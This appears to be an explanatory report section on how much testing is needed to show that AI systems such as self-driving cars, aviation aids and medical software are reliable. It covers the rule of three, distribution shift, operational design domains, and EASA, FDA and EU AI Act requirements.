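Suppose a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its probability of failure in each trial is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

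$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is no higher than $3/n$, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of that length. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is too rough for six trials, where the exact equation gives a limit of 39%.

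To show that a driving system fails less than once per million hours, a company therefore needs about three million hours of driving without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 3.4 years to drive that many. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

Uber's test cars had driven the route of the fatal crash in Tempe about 50,000 times. Even 50,000 drives without a failure would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1 in 17,000 drives.

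A system that barely meets the target will usually fail the test. The table shows the chance that a system completes three million hours without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|
| One per million hours | 5% |
| One per 2 million hours | 22% |
| One per 10 million hours | 74% |
| One per 30 million hours | 90% |

A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a system many times safer than the target, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

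The trials also have to be independent. A model that made no mistakes on the 600 brain recordings from 30 people would seem to have an error rate below 0.5%, but with only 30 independent cases the limit is about 10%.

### When test conditions differ from use

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the average failure rate under the test conditions. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of a car's three million test hours, and the company then offers the car in a region where fog accounts for 20% of driving. The car has been tested in fog for only 30,000 hours, so it could fail once every 10,000 hours in fog and still have a 5% chance of passing the test. At that rate, failures in fog would occur 20 times per million hours of driving in the new region, which is 20 times the target.

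This follows from importance weighting. If no condition is more than $W$ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $W$ times the rate in testing. The limit then becomes

$$p_{\text{use}} \le \frac{3W}{n}$$

In the example, $W$ is 20, so the company would need 60 million test hours with the old mix of weather, but three million if 20% of them were in fog. A test without any fog would set no limit.

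Even correct weights don't help after a concept shift, such as a new traffic law that changes the right response to a familiar sign. They also don't help after a software update, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't. A company that updated its cars' software every month would need about 4,100 cars driving nonstop to complete three million hours before each update.

Testing rare hazards directly takes far less time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 hours. For this hazard to cause less than one failure per million hours, the car must fail in fewer than 1 in 100 such encounters, and 300 staged encounters without a failure are enough to show that. The result depends on estimating correctly how often the hazard occurs and on staging encounters that resemble real ones. Staged testing also covers only hazards someone has thought of, so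 ordinary driving is still needed to find others.

### Limits on where a system may operate

Restricting a system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is specified to work, reduces the gap between testing and use. If the company in the example doesn't allow the car to drive itself in fog, its 2.97 million test hours in clear weather put an upper bound of almost exactly one per million hours on the failure rate.

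The limit works only if the car or its operator detects fog when it arrives and can stop safely. Testers therefore have to check this response as well as how the car drives in permitted conditions. Checking the response can be harder, because detectors often fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, and Tesla's software for recognising poor visibility missed it in several crashes.

For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The crash in Tempe falls mainly under ISO 21448, because the car's sensors were working.

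Developers who follow ISO 21448 test the system in scenarios they know to be hazardous, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle. They also search for unknown hazards, for example with long road trials or randomised simulations. They must set and justify a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, but the standard doesn't impose one failure rate on every vehicle. Two companies can therefore follow it and require very different amounts of test driving.

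### Aviation guidance

Testing alone can't establish the failure rates that aviation requires. For large aircraft, established guidance limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop. Engineers instead combine tests with analysis of the design and evidence that they developed it carefully. This approach is harder to apply to a neural network, because nobody writes down the rules it follows.

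The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to extend this kind of evidence to training data and the learning process. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes robustness tests and checks for representative data in its list of evidence that a system works safely in its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask whether tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

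The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. If someone fully and independently verifies everything a tool produces, EASA might not require the tool to be qualified. The agency adds that simply placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough, which is consistent with the crashes that Uber's operator and Boeing's pilots did not prevent.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's guidance gives developers little help in turning assumptions about the whole system's operating conditions into requirements for its learned component. For example, a landing aid may have to work "by day in light rain", but its developers need to know how many drops on the lens, how much glare and how little contrast the network must tolerate. Without those limits, they can't tell whether their test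 images cover the operating conditions.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, but they aren't in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency's responses were still pending on 10 September. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

### Changes to medical software

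A model in medical software may need retraining when patients or scanners change. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Guidance the agency finalised in December 2024 describes an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer asks the FDA to authorise specific future changes in advance.

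The plan describes each planned change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its benefits and risks. The testing part specifies the data, the performance measures and the results an update must achieve. The guidance isn't binding, and it sets no single pass mark for all devices.

The pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain an X-ray model for a new scanner if the retrained model's sensitivity is above 90%, and the manufacturer tests it on 500 images from ill patients. If the model detects 450 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could easily be lower. To show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 90%, the model would have to detect about 462.

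### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these systems include safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 15 contains the main robustness requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which seem to include corrupted and malformed inputs. Where appropriate, it must also be protected against adversarial examples. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

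Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and lists no tests. Article 9 requires developers to test a system against preset measures and thresholds before selling it, but doesn't specify the thresholds. A guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, *Article 15*, suggests documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions as evidence of compliance. The guide is an interpretation, not law, but a developer without such reports would struggle to show that a system is robust.

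Developers must also state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its instructions. A hospital would learn much more from separate results for each important condition, with the number of cases tested, than from an average.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the time of that update, they had completed only one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

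The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley describes the changes, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

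Article 15 doesn't apply directly to AI in cars or aircraft. Under *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, only a few of the Act's other articles apply to products covered by certain EU laws, including those on motor vehicles and civil aviation. Requirements like those in Article 15 have to come from each sector's own rules, and EASA describes its proposal as a response to the AI Act. The 2026 changes also moved machinery into this group of products.

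Some older systems will be exempt from the requirements even after the new dates. According to Cooley, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design doesn't materially change. The exemption applies even if a distribution shift has made the unchanged design riskier.
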